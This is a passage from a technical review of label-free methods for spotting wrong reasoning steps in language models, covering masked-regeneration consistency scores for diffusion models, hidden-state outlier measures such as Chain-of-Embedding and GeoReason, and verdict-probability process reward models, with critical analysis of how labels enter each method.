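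The score that Ruan and colleagues compute also differs from the formula, because it uses one masking rate instead of an average over all of them and mostly compares finished texts instead of probabilities. DiSE, from *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, is closer to the formula. It scores an output by the probability that the model would regenerate its tokens, given the full text as context.

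### The distance bound and stable errors

Ruan and colleagues offer a geometric argument as well. Let z be the embedding of a solution, T(z) the average embedding after one round of masking and rebuilding, and z* the closest valid solution. They derive the bound

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − T(z)‖ / (1 − κ)

so a solution that barely changes when the model rebuilds it must be close to a valid one. The proof rests on two assumptions. Valid solutions are fixed points, meaning that T(z*) = z*, and near them T is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two points to at most κ times what it was, with κ below 1. By the triangle inequality,

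‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − T(z)‖ + ‖T(z) − T(z*)‖ ≤ ‖z − T(z)‖ + κ‖z − z*‖

and moving the last term to the left gives the bound. With κ = 0.5, the solution is at most twice as far from a valid one as the rebuilding moved it. With κ = 0.95, the factor is 20.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions exclude the most important case for a checker to catch, which is a wrong solution w that the model rebuilds perfectly, so that T(w) = w. The right-hand side of the bound is then zero, which puts w at zero distance from a valid solution. The only way to avoid this contradiction is to assume that w lies outside the region where T contracts towards valid solutions. A user who sees a perfect reconstruction can't tell whether the solution is valid or a stable error outside that region.

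The appendix has a related problem. It defines the set of valid points as all the fixed points of T and assumes that correct solutions are among them. Under that definition, z* is the nearest stable text, whether right or wrong. The contraction assumption also conflicts with the idea of a "manifold", a continuous surface of valid solutions. If two slightly different wordings u and v were both fixed points in the same region, then ‖u − v‖ = ‖T(u) − T(v)‖ ≤ κ‖u − v‖, which is possible only if u and v are identical. Ruan and colleagues say that their propositions are motivating results under assumptions, not strict guarantees for real models.

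Ruan and colleagues also looked for stable errors in their data. They described each of 8,000 GSM8K solutions by its six scores, estimated how densely other solutions cluster around it, and compared this density with the mean of the six scores. Density and mean score rose together (rank correlation 0.893). Only 18 solutions (0.2%) had a high density and a mean below 0.5, compared with the 12.3% expected if density and mean score were unrelated. The researchers conclude that stable errors are almost absent, but a search below 0.5 can't find these errors, because a wrong solution that the model rebuilds has a high mean score by definition.

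Their results with a threshold of 0.75, below which the model resamples a solution, are a better indication. On held-out GSM8K problems, they report that over 85% of the accepted solutions were correct and that the threshold accepted over 80% of the correct ones. LLaDA solves 70.5% of GSM8K problems, so if the rates were exactly 85% and 80%, about a third of its wrong solutions would pass.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, observed stable errors directly. They trained LLaDA on Sudoku reasoning and tested it on 190 small (4 × 4) puzzles, each with a single solution. When they masked one wrong cell and kept everything else, the model gave the same wrong digit a mean probability of 0.869. This rose to 0.962 when they waited until sixteen steps after the model had filled in the cell. In 77 failed puzzles, they used the solution to mask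 exactly the wrong cells, and the model repaired only 6 puzzles. Also masking part of the preceding reasoning raised this to 13 at the best fixed setting. In these puzzles, the model tends to rebuild the same error because the remaining text was written to fit it.

BMC hides far more of the solution than Oh and colleagues did, which is probably why it works. Frković and colleagues studied a decoder that masks doubtful tokens again while the model is writing. LLaDA restored about 75 to 90% of these tokens unchanged, and Dream restored 80 to 95%. The rate was nearly the same whether the final answer was right or wrong, so hiding a few tokens reveals almost nothing about correctness. In their own tests on GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues also found that hiding more tokens works better, up to a point. The AUROC rises from 0.672 with 30% of the tokens masked to 0.712 at 50%, 0.794 at 70% and 0.889 at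 90%. It falls back to 0.712 when they mask everything, which amounts to solving the problem again in 16 steps and comparing the results.

### Results on LLaDA and Dream

Ruan and colleagues compared BMC with three other label-free scores on GSM8K, MATH, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and GPQA (expert-level science questions). Model confidence is the average probability of the tokens, each measured when the decoder fills it in. Self-consistency samples ten solutions and takes the share that give the most common answer. For self-evaluation, the model reads its own solution and states how likely it is to be correct. The figures are AUROCs over whole solutions.

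| Model | Score | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Model confidence | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.550 | 0.482 |
| LLaDA | Self-consistency | 0.872 | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.539 |
| LLaDA | Self-evaluation | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.529 |
| LLaDA | BMC | 0.893 | 0.820 | 0.777 | 0.678 |
| Dream | Model confidence | 0.641 | 0.522 | 0.463 | 0.468 |
| Dream | Self-consistency | 0.684 | 0.675 | 0.708 | 0.527 |
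| Dream | Self-evaluation | 0.565 | 0.525 | 0.570 | 0.539 |
| Dream | BMC | 0.898 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.605 |

BMC comes first in every column. On LLaDA, its lead over self-consistency is small for mathematics and much larger for GPQA. It also needs far less computation. Its four rounds of 16 steps add 64 denoising steps to the 1,024 that produced the solution, while the ten samples for self-consistency take 10,240. Two other LLaDA models, one of them with 16 billion parameters, reached 0.858 and 0.853 on GSM8K.

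The larger lead on Dream reflects the weakness of self-consistency as much as the strength of BMC. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, point out that diffusion models usually run at a low temperature, which makes sampling less random, so repeated samples are often nearly identical. Agreement among them is then weak evidence that an answer is correct. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over ten Dream solutions solved 72.5% of GSM8K problems, against 72.0% for a single solution.

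LLaDA answers 24.8% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly, which is what guessing would give. If it were guessing every time, its correct answers should be no more stable than its wrong ones, and the AUROC should be near 0.5, but it is 0.678. The model may reliably get some questions right and consistently choose wrong options on others. Or some responses may contain no readable answer, which makes them both wrong and likely to fail the final-answer match. Ruan and colleagues don't separate these cases, so it is unclear how much of the 0.678 reflects reasoning.

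The confidence baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. *The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) finds that LLaDA's confidence on mathematics is badly calibrated, with an average gap of 31.2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but discriminates well. Both are possible because a score can be consistently far too high and still rank solutions in the right order. BMC does differ from confidence, though, since their rank correlation is only 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.08 on GPQA.

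### Which scores carry the signal

Ruan and colleagues also tested each score separately on GSM8K, including cross-entropy, which is the surprisal of the hidden tokens. The likelihood argument uses cross-entropy, but the final BMC score does not include it.

| Score used | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.576 |
| Character similarity | 0.638 |
| Token accuracy | 0.640 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.659 |
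| Intrinsic confidence | 0.699 |
| Number retention | 0.796 |
| Final-answer match | 0.819 |
| Token accuracy, semantic similarity and confidence | 0.684 |
| The same three with number retention | 0.753 |
| All six, equal weights | 0.821 |
| All six and cross-entropy, equal weights | 0.794 |
| All six, optimised weights | 0.880 |

Cross-entropy is the closest of these measures to density estimation, and it performs worst. Adding it to the other six lowers the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.794. This fits poorly with the theory, which justifies BMC by its closeness to likelihood, because the score works better the further it is from likelihood. Ruan and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's poor performance to tokens that don't affect the result, much as averaging over a step dilutes the surprisal of a wrong digit.

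Final-answer match alone reaches an AUROC of 0.819, and adding the other five scores, with all six weighted equally, raises it by only 0.002. Adding scores that measure wording can lower the AUROC. Number retention alone reaches 0.796, but combining it with token accuracy, semantic similarity and confidence reduces this to 0.753. When Ruan and colleagues removed final-answer match from the full score, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.753, the largest drop for any component.

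Most of the signal on GSM8K therefore seems to come from the stability of the answer rather than from rebuilding the steps. Number retention isn't independent evidence against this, because the final answer is one of the numbers, and a solution often states it more than once. Many of the other numbers come from the question, which is still in the model's input, so the model can copy them without reasoning. It can also match the final answer by copying it. If a solution states its answer three times in single tokens, at least one copy survives the masking 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), whether the answer is right or wrong.

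The tests on programming support this reading. A program has no final answer to compare, so Ruan and colleagues compared the syntactic structure of the two versions and the tokens that had changed. BMC's AUROC was 0.687 on the HumanEval benchmark, against 0.683 for self-evaluation, and 0.662 on MBPP, against 0.651 for self-consistency, so its lead almost disappears. Code also differs from arithmetic in other ways, so the missing answer may not be the whole reason.

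Ichihara and colleagues measured answer stability without any of the other scores. They kept the first 10, 50 or 90% of a solution, masked the rest, and had the model write a new ending. On three mathematics benchmarks with half the solution kept, models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues (2026) had earlier observed something similar in left-to-right models, using a successor to the older checks that hides the end of the solution instead of a number in the question. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the right answer often appears midway through denoising and that later steps overwrite it, so an unstable answer may still be right.

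### Whether labels chose the weights

The increase from 0.821 to 0.880 depends on weights that Ruan and colleagues call "optimized" and "task-specific", without explaining how they chose them. The appendix describes the resampling and training settings in some detail, but it doesn't give the weights, the data used to find them or the quantity they maximise. Ruan and colleagues may have used their judgment about which scores matter in which subject. More likely, they searched for the weights that gave the highest AUROC, which would require outcome labels. The word "task-specific" suggests a separate search for each kind of problem.

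With equal weights, which need no labels, BMC scores 0.821 on GSM8K, below self-consistency's 0.872. A user without labeled answers should probably expect a score closer to this lower BMC figure, with a small fraction of the computation self-consistency needs. Ruan and colleagues don't report equal-weight results for the other benchmarks, so we can't tell whether BMC's large lead on GPQA would hold with equal weights.

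Labels may also have influenced the choice of masking rate. The AUROC is 0.794 at 70%, 0.889 at 90% and 0.712 at 100%, so choosing 90% matters more than the weights do. If the researchers picked 90% from these results, they used the correct answers to GSM8K problems, although they kept the same rate for the other benchmarks. The resampling threshold of 0.75 does depend on outcome labels, because the researchers tuned it on GSM8K solutions marked correct or incorrect. This doesn't affect the AUROCs, which need no threshold.

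Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. The same paper reports 0.873, 0.880, 0.889 and 0.893 in different tables for what appear to be the default settings. That spread of 0.020 is about as large as BMC's lead over self-consistency on GSM8K.

### Hiding one step at a time

BMC gives one score to a whole solution. The closest Ruan and colleagues come to testing steps is four examples in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed:

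- One solution contains the equation "5 − 12 = 5/3 = 2" and scores 0.545.
- One computes the cost of a single contact lens when the question asks about a pair, reaches the right number by coincidence, and scores 0.569.
- One states that 180 toys are left without showing the subtraction 400 − 20 − 200, and scores 0.378.
- One changes 96 potatoes to 99 and back again, and scores 0.537.

All four are below the average of about 0.60 for wrong solutions, so a low BMC score can reflect something other than a wrong answer. But Ruan and colleagues define such "spurious successes" as solutions with a right answer and a BMC score below the threshold, so every example had to have a low score. They don't report how many low-scoring solutions had sound reasoning, or how many flawed ones scored high. The lowest-scoring solution may not contain an error. The missing subtraction does give 180, so the ProcessBench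 annotators probably wouldn't have counted the gap as an error.

To locate a faulty step, one would have to mask the steps one at a time, rebuild each from the rest of the solution, and compare the result with the original. But the later steps can repeat the error. If the hidden step is "17 × 24 = 418" and the next is "418 + 5 = 423", the model can copy the 418 instead of multiplying. The Sudoku result suggests that it usually would, since the wrong digits became more probable once the model had written more text around them.

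Masking all the later steps as well removes this source of copying, but the model also loses the advantage of having context on both sides of the hidden step. It then has to predict the next step from the earlier ones, which a left-to-right model can do equally well. A compromise would be to mask only the later numbers that depend on the hidden step, but this requires a program that can trace how each number follows from the others.

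Comparing the two versions is also harder for a step than for a solution. The strongest BMC score, final-answer match, has no direct equivalent in the middle of a solution, where several steps may be valid. In the ProcessBench problem about cos 568°, the solution subtracts 360° to get 208°. The model could instead write 568° as 540° + 28°, which is just as correct but shares almost no numbers with the original. The replacement must also fit into the same number of tokens, because the masks hold fixed positions. Short steps have few tokens to compare, so their scores would be noisy. An eight-step solution with four masks per step and 16 denoising steps per mask would take 512 denoising steps, half the compute needed to write a new solution.

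Ruan and colleagues report no test against step labels. ProcessBench could provide one, but left-to-right models wrote its solutions, and a diffusion model might have trouble rebuilding their style.

Sudoku avoids most of these difficulties because every cell has exactly one right digit. Oh and colleagues used it to test how well the model's confidence in each cell separates wrong digits from right ones. On finished puzzles, confidence had an AUROC of 0.685. They also trained a simple probe on the model's hidden states, using the correct digits as labels, and it reached 0.838 on the same cells. The hidden states therefore contained information about individual errors that the model's confidence didn't show.

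## Looking for unusual steps among the model's hidden states

A token's probability is a single number, but the model computes it from a hidden state made up of several thousand. The Sudoku probe showed that these extra numbers can be informative, though without labels a checker can't learn which of them matter for correctness. It can still learn which hidden states are typical and flag steps whose states are unusual, or it can look for unusual changes from one state to the next.

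### Turning a step into a vector

A 30-token step in a 32-layer model has 960 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. To compare steps of different lengths, a checker has to reduce each step to one vector. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, do this by mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of the step's n tokens at one layer:

h = (1/n) Σ aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the hidden state of the j-th token, and they use the last layer. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses only the hidden state of the token just before the next step begins, because by then the model has processed the whole step.

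Averaging hidden states over a step dilutes a local error, as averaging surprisal does. If a wrong digit moves one token's hidden state by a distance of 10 and leaves the other 39 tokens of the step unchanged, the average moves by only 0.25. Using a single token's hidden state avoids this, but that token is often a full stop or a line break, so the method works only if the model has carried information about the error forward to that token.

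Both kinds of vector reflect much besides correctness. Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and a simple classifier could tell first steps from all others with over 99% accuracy at every layer. A correct fifth step may therefore look unusual when compared with mostly early steps. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues argue in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) that the main directions of variation among states from wrong solutions would reflect the topic and difficulty of the problems rather than the errors. They cancel out these features by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which requires outcome labels.

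### Measuring how unusual a vector is

A checker with a reference set of step vectors can score a new step by its average distance to the ten closest vectors in the set. This works even if ordinary steps form several separate clusters. However, it weights all directions equally, even though hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It uses the mean μ of the reference set and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how these variations go together:

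D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ effectively divides each deviation by the usual spread in its direction. Suppose the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A step 10 units from the mean in the first direction has D = 1, while a step 3 units away in the second has D = 3. The second step is more unusual, although it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance.

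Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. For hidden states with 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with 4,096 reference steps or fewer, the estimate has no inverse. Researchers can avoid this by projecting the vectors onto a few dozen directions or by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, but both choices affect which deviations count as unusual.

The Mahalanobis distance D is a form of density estimation, because −D²/2 is, apart from a constant, the log-density of a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. As with the coin tosses, the most probable point isn't typical. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary vector has a D of about 64, and a D near 0 would be very unusual.

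Generative models can learn more complicated distributions than a single normal distribution. An autoencoder compresses each vector h into a much shorter code and rebuilds it as ĥ, and is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² over the reference set. A large error on a new vector, called a reconstruction failure, suggests that the vector doesn't follow the patterns in that set. If the autoencoder has only linear layers, the error measures how far the vector lies outside the reference set's main directions of variation.

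A normalising flow learns an invertible function f that turns the reference vectors into standard normal noise. This gives a log-density for any vector:

log p(h) = log N(f(h)) + log |det J(h)|

N is the standard normal density, and J is the matrix of f's derivatives, which accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around h. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from vectors. To score a step, the checker adds noise to the step's vector, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This resembles Bidirectional Manifold Consistency, but uses noise instead of masks and vectors instead of text.

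All of these models can train on unlabelled steps, but they still measure only how rare a step is. An autoencoder with enough capacity may reconstruct faulty steps as accurately as sound ones, and a density model may assign a faulty step a high density, as the image models did with unfamiliar photographs.

### Labels in the reference set

Someone has to label steps as correct to build a reference set of correct steps, so a score that measures distance from "correct reasoning" depends on labels. Using all steps as the reference set avoids the labels, but the set includes the errors the checker is supposed to find.

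How much this matters depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a share e of the reference steps are wrong, and the mean of the wrong steps lies a distance δ from the mean of the correct ones. The mean of the whole set is then eδ from the correct steps' mean and (1 − e)δ from the wrong steps' mean. If 5% of the steps are wrong, these distances are 0.05δ and 0.95δ, so the wrong steps still stand out. If half are wrong, the distances are equal, and if more than half are wrong, the correct steps are the outliers. The distance to the nearest neighbours has a different weakness, because a common mistake has many other instances of the same mistake close to it.

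Comparing a model's steps with textbook solutions, which are plentiful and mostly correct, still relies on a form of labelling, because authors and editors have checked those solutions. The model's steps may also look unusual beside them only because the style is different.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use labels openly. They take the hidden states at the start and end of a model's reasoning and subtract the first from the second at each of the L layers, which gives a set of differences Δ. They average these differences over 10,000 correct solutions to get a "success" centroid, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get a "failure" centroid. The distance from a new solution to a centroid V is

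d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δₗ − Vₗ‖

and CLUE accepts the solution if it is closer to the success centroid. Liang and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it involves no gradient descent, but every solution behind the centroids has an outcome label.

On solutions to the AIME 2024 competition by the 1.5-billion-parameter model Nemotron, CLUE accepted 72.9% of the correct ones and rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 80.9%. Rejecting every solution would have scored about 55%. On solutions by the larger Polaris-4B, CLUE's accuracy was about the same, at 81.1%, but this is much less impressive because its acceptance rates imply that accepting every solution would have scored about 78%. CLUE rejected only 51.3% of Polaris's wrong solutions.

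A clustering algorithm could divide the solutions into two groups without labels, but it wouldn't show which group was the successful one. The groups might also differ in topic or length rather than correctness.

Other reference points also depend on labels. Sun and colleagues average the steps of correct solutions into an "ideal trajectory" and measure how far a new solution strays from it at each step. Li and colleagues do something similar for individual attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. They select the heads to monitor by AUROC, which uses outcome labels a second time.

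### Chain-of-Embedding

A checker can do without a reference set by comparing an answer's hidden states with one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, follow an answer through the layers of the model. They average the hidden states of all its tokens at each layer, which gives a path h₀, h₁, …, h_L from the input embedding to the last layer. For each move from one layer to the next, they compute a distance and an angle:

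Mₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

Aₗ = arccos( hₗ₊₁ · hₗ / (‖hₗ₊₁‖ ‖hₗ‖) )

The first of their two scores, CoE-R, divides these by the distance M* and the angle A* between the two ends of the path:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ ( Mₗ/M* − Aₗ/A* )

The sum of Mₗ/M* is the length of the path divided by the length of the direct route, so it is 1 for a straight path and higher for a detour. The sum of Aₗ/A* is the same ratio for angles. For example, a path through (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) has moves of length 2.24 and 2, and the direct route is 2.24, so the length ratio is 1.89. Each move turns the vector by 45°, and the ends are 90° apart, so the angle ratio is 1. CoE-R is (1.89 − 1)/2, or about 0.45.

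The second score, CoE-C, represents each move as an arrow of length Mₗ pointing in direction Aₗ, adds up the arrows and divides the length of the result by L:

CoE-C = (1/L) | Σ Mₗ e^(iAₗ) |

Wang and colleagues designed CoE-C so that a single extreme value would have less influence. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel, so variation in the angles lowers the score. If every move has the same angle, nothing cancels, and the score is the same whether that angle is 10° or 60°.

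Neither formula has trained parameters, and computing the scores takes milliseconds, but labels did influence the design. Wang and colleagues first compared right and wrong answers by Qwen2-7B-Instruct on four datasets and found that right answers had longer detours in distance and smaller ones in angle. CoE-R therefore adds the distance term and subtracts the angle term. Their later evaluation includes the same four datasets, so these signs may work better on those tests than on a new model or subject.

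Wang and colleagues scored whole answers, but Zhao and colleagues later applied both scores, CoE-C and CoE-R, to single steps of medical reasoning, where the errors were factual. On exam questions from MedMCQA, CoE-C reached an AUROC of 0.656 with a Qwen model and 0.602 with a Llama model, compared with 0.626 and 0.545 for entropy. CoE-R was lower, at 0.584 and 0.532. On biology questions, the AUROCs for the two scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. Both scores did better than chance without training on step labels, but they would still produce many false alarms.

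### GeoReason

Alvarez and Baheri's system, GeoReason, follows a solution from step to step rather than from layer to layer. If zₜ is the vector for step t after some processing, its velocity and acceleration are

vₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

aₜ = ‖zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂‖

For example, if the first three steps lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the third has velocity 1 and acceleration 0, because the speed and direction have not changed. If the fourth lies at (2, 3), its velocity is 3 and its acceleration about 3.2. GeoReason treats such a jump as a sign of an error. It also uses the step's position, its distance from the centre, a running average of recent movement and a measure of whether the direction has changed.

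The processing that produces zₜ depends on step labels. GeoReason first subtracts the mean of the solution's own correct steps and divides by their spread. It then projects the result onto the 16 directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps, which are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the first errors, and μ₀ and C₀ those of the correct steps. A small neural network, the "teacher", turns the movement features into an error probability. Alvarez and Baheri explain the features as summaries of a weighted squared distance to the cloud of correct steps. If the weights are the inverse covariance matrix, that distance is the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant.

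The teacher can't check new solutions, because it needs to know which of their steps are correct before it can compute the features. Alvarez and Baheri therefore train a second network, the "student", that reads only the raw hidden states of the whole solution. Its training loss is

λ × (error against the step labels) + (1 − λ) × (difference from the teacher)

The student needs no labels at inference, but its training depends on step labels. Even with λ = 0, it would learn from the teacher's outputs, which come from those labels.

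These results are on ProcessBench. To locate the first error, all the methods also use a threshold that Alvarez and Baheri chose on labelled validation data.

| Method | Labels used to build the score | AUROC over steps | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Training steps and the tested solution's own steps | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | Training steps | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | Training steps | 0.678 | 24.4% |
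| Token entropy | None | 0.571 | 46.3% |
| Token perplexity | None | 0.512 | 43.2% |

Alvarez and Baheri claim that the student beats baselines like entropy, but it only ranks steps better. It correctly identifies the first error less often than entropy does. They don't explain the difference. If their accuracy figure includes solutions with no errors, a detector that rarely flags anything would be right about most of those, which may raise entropy's accuracy.

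Alvarez and Baheri regard the teacher's result as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but part of it may come from the way the teacher uses labels. Including a step in a group pulls the group's mean toward that step, so the step tends to lie closer to the mean than a similar step outside the group. If the step vectors were pure noise, unrelated to correctness, then in a solution with three correct steps, the squared distance from the mean of those steps would be twice as large on average for a wrong step as for a correct one. In 16 dimensions, ranking steps by this distance would give an AUROC of about 0.91, the same as the teacher's score. With five correct steps, the AUROC would be about 0.79.

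Real hidden states aren't noise, so this doesn't prove that the teacher's score is an artefact, but it makes the score poor evidence of a signal. The same effect could help explain why the teacher's AUROC stays between 0.90 and 0.92 when Alvarez and Baheri train it on one language model and test it on another. It can't fully explain the teacher's behaviour, because the teacher's AUROC on ProcessBench falls to 0.592 when they leave that dataset out of training.

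The student has no such advantage at inference, and its results depend heavily on its training data. When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same language model, its AUROC was about 0.94. On a different language model, its AUROC ranged from 0.334 to 0.585, so in some cases it tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. On datasets left out of training, it ranged from 0.513 to 0.625.

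Its AUROC of 0.998 on PRM800K should also be treated with caution. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, so if the solutions end there, the faulty step is usually the last one. The student reads the solution in both directions, so it could learn to recognise a solution that breaks off before giving an answer.

Alvarez and Baheri also prove that a threshold on the distance score will usually find the first error, assuming the error scores above the normal variation among correct steps by a clear margin. They note that if a model makes an error while its hidden states look like those of correct reasoning, no detector that uses only the geometry of those states can be sure to find it.

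### Whether errors involve more or less movement

Without labels, a user of a movement score must know in advance whether to flag the steps that move a lot or those that move very little. The studies differ on which to flag.

Sun and colleagues measured the distance between the model's hidden states at successive steps in solutions to GSM8K problems. The distance between the first and second steps was almost the same in solutions with right final answers (170.1) as in those with wrong ones (169.8). But the distance between the last two steps was 5% shorter in the wrong solutions, and the distance between the last step and the answer was 12% shorter.

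Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured movement between neighbouring tokens. Their score, StALT, averages this movement over a solution of T tokens:

StALT = (1/(T−1)) Σₜ Σₗ wₜₗ ‖hₜₗ − hₜ₋₁,ₗ‖

Here hₜₗ is the hidden state of token t at layer l. For each token, the weights wₜₗ add up to 1 across layers and grow exponentially with how much the token's state changes from the layer before. If one layer's change is 5 larger than another's, it gets about 148 times as much weight, so a few layers can dominate the score.

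In models trained to reason at length, correct solutions moved more than incorrect ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, StALT had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 for three Qwen3 models. Preferring shorter solutions did about as well, at 0.70 to 0.78. But Furuya and Tanimura found that StALT still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length from Qwen3-4B, so it isn't only a measure of length. For two models without this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, StALT was close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.56.

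Without the layer weights, the average movement between tokens is related to correctness in opposite directions in different models. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72 for the Qwen3 models but 0.37 and 0.40 for the two others, where correct solutions had less movement. Chain-of-Embedding's CoE-R score showed the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68 on those two models, in line with Wang and colleagues' findings, but 0.29 to 0.42 on the Qwen3 models.

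| Study | Movement | Setting | In errors, movement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Between layers, whole answers | Qwen2-7B, four datasets | Smaller in distance, larger in angle |
| Zhao and colleagues | Between layers, single steps | Medical questions | Larger |
| Sun and colleagues | Between steps | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Smaller, in late steps only |
| Furuya and Tanimura | Between tokens | Qwen3, MATH-500 | Smaller |
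| Furuya and Tanimura | Between tokens | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | Larger |

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing single steps. They plotted each step's path through the layers and found that the paths of factually wrong steps were more erratic, mainly in the middle and late layers. The difference remained when they compared steps of similar length and layout. They then trained a probe, PULSE, on labelled steps to detect errors, so their AUROCs don't measure how well a fixed rule such as "more movement means an error" would work.

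Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies judge different units. Sun and colleagues, like Furuya and Tanimura, group whole solutions by their final answer, while Zhao and colleagues label individual steps. A wrong solution could move little overall but still jump suddenly at the faulty step. This difference can't explain the reversals within Furuya and Tanimura's results, though, because they used the same problems and measures for every model. A user with an unfamiliar model would have to guess which direction indicates an error or check it on labelled examples.

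Movement may also reflect something other than correctness. Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of problems, then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. They interpret StALT as a sign of how much internal reasoning the model does, which falls when the model can rely on memorised patterns. If they are right, both easy correct steps and habitual mistakes would show little movement.

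### Wrong steps that resemble ordinary ones

Outlier detection assumes that a wrong step's hidden states lie away from those of normal steps. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this. They divided solutions into passages and had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion or doing arithmetic. Using only solutions with correct final answers, they then fitted probes to identify the operation from the hidden states.

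Next, they applied the probes to Qwen3-8B solutions with wrong final answers, in which GPT-5 had marked passages with explicit errors. The probes identified the operation with an average AUROC of 0.955 on these passages, compared with 0.971 on error-free passages of the same operations from the same solutions. Using only the middle token of each passage instead of the mean gave 0.920 and 0.937. So even when the model multiplies incorrectly, its hidden states closely resemble those of correct multiplication.

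A detector that compares a step with all other steps can flag a correct step and pass a false one, much as surprisal can. The false step "17 × 24 = 418" would probably lie among the many other arithmetic steps, while a correct step of a rarer kind, such as one that breaks the problem into smaller parts, could lie far from most other steps.

The result doesn't rule out a detector based on hidden states. The probes use only seven dimensions, which Jeong and colleagues chose for separating the operations. Errors might stand out in other directions. The samples are also small, with at most 30 erroneous passages per operation, and GPT-5 may have missed some errors.

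The small drop in AUROC was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, while recall showed little difference. This suggests comparing each step only with others of the same operation, for example a multiplication with other multiplications. Such a comparison would need labels for the operations but not for correctness. Jeong and colleagues did not test error detection and leave using their probes for it to future work.

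## The probability the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect"

Surprisal measures how probable a step is, which is a poor guide to whether the step is right. A checker can instead put a verdict after the step and measure the probability the model gives that verdict. After "17 × 24 = 418", for example, it compares the probability of a token meaning "correct" with that of a token meaning "incorrect". The checker thus takes P(wrong | step) directly from the model instead of trying to infer it from P(step).

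Using the probability of a verdict avoids one of the main problems with surprisal. An odd word or an unexpected substitution makes a step less probable, but it doesn't necessarily make the verdict "incorrect" more probable. Familiar mistakes are still a problem, because a model that often makes a mistake may just as often judge it correct. The method is limited by how well models can recognise errors, whether their own or those of other models.

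*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes verifiers that write out an analysis before giving a verdict and verifiers that give the verdict immediately. Immediate verdicts take much less compute, since the model can read a whole solution and produce a probability for every verdict in one pass. But the model can't write out any calculations before it judges.

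### From verdicts to the first error

The most developed label-free method of this kind is uPRM (unsupervised process reward model). In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and tell it to act as a strict judge of mathematics and answer only "+" or "−". They present the solution as a conversation in which the user gives one step at a time and the model replies to each with a mark.

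After each step, they read the probabilities of the two marks and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives 0.72 to "+", 0.08 to "−" and the rest to other tokens, p⁺ is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9, and p⁻ is 0.1. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺(t)

This is the log-probability of a "+" after every step before j and a "−" after step j. For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of log p⁺(t) over all the steps. Suppose a three-step solution has p⁺ values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7:

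| Candidate | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.108 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.252 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, and the checker flags step 2. A candidate error's score doesn't depend on later steps, so the checker doesn't need a rule for whether a valid inference from a false premise counts as correct. The 0.7 for step 3 is conditional on step 2 being labeled "+", because that label is part of the model's input.

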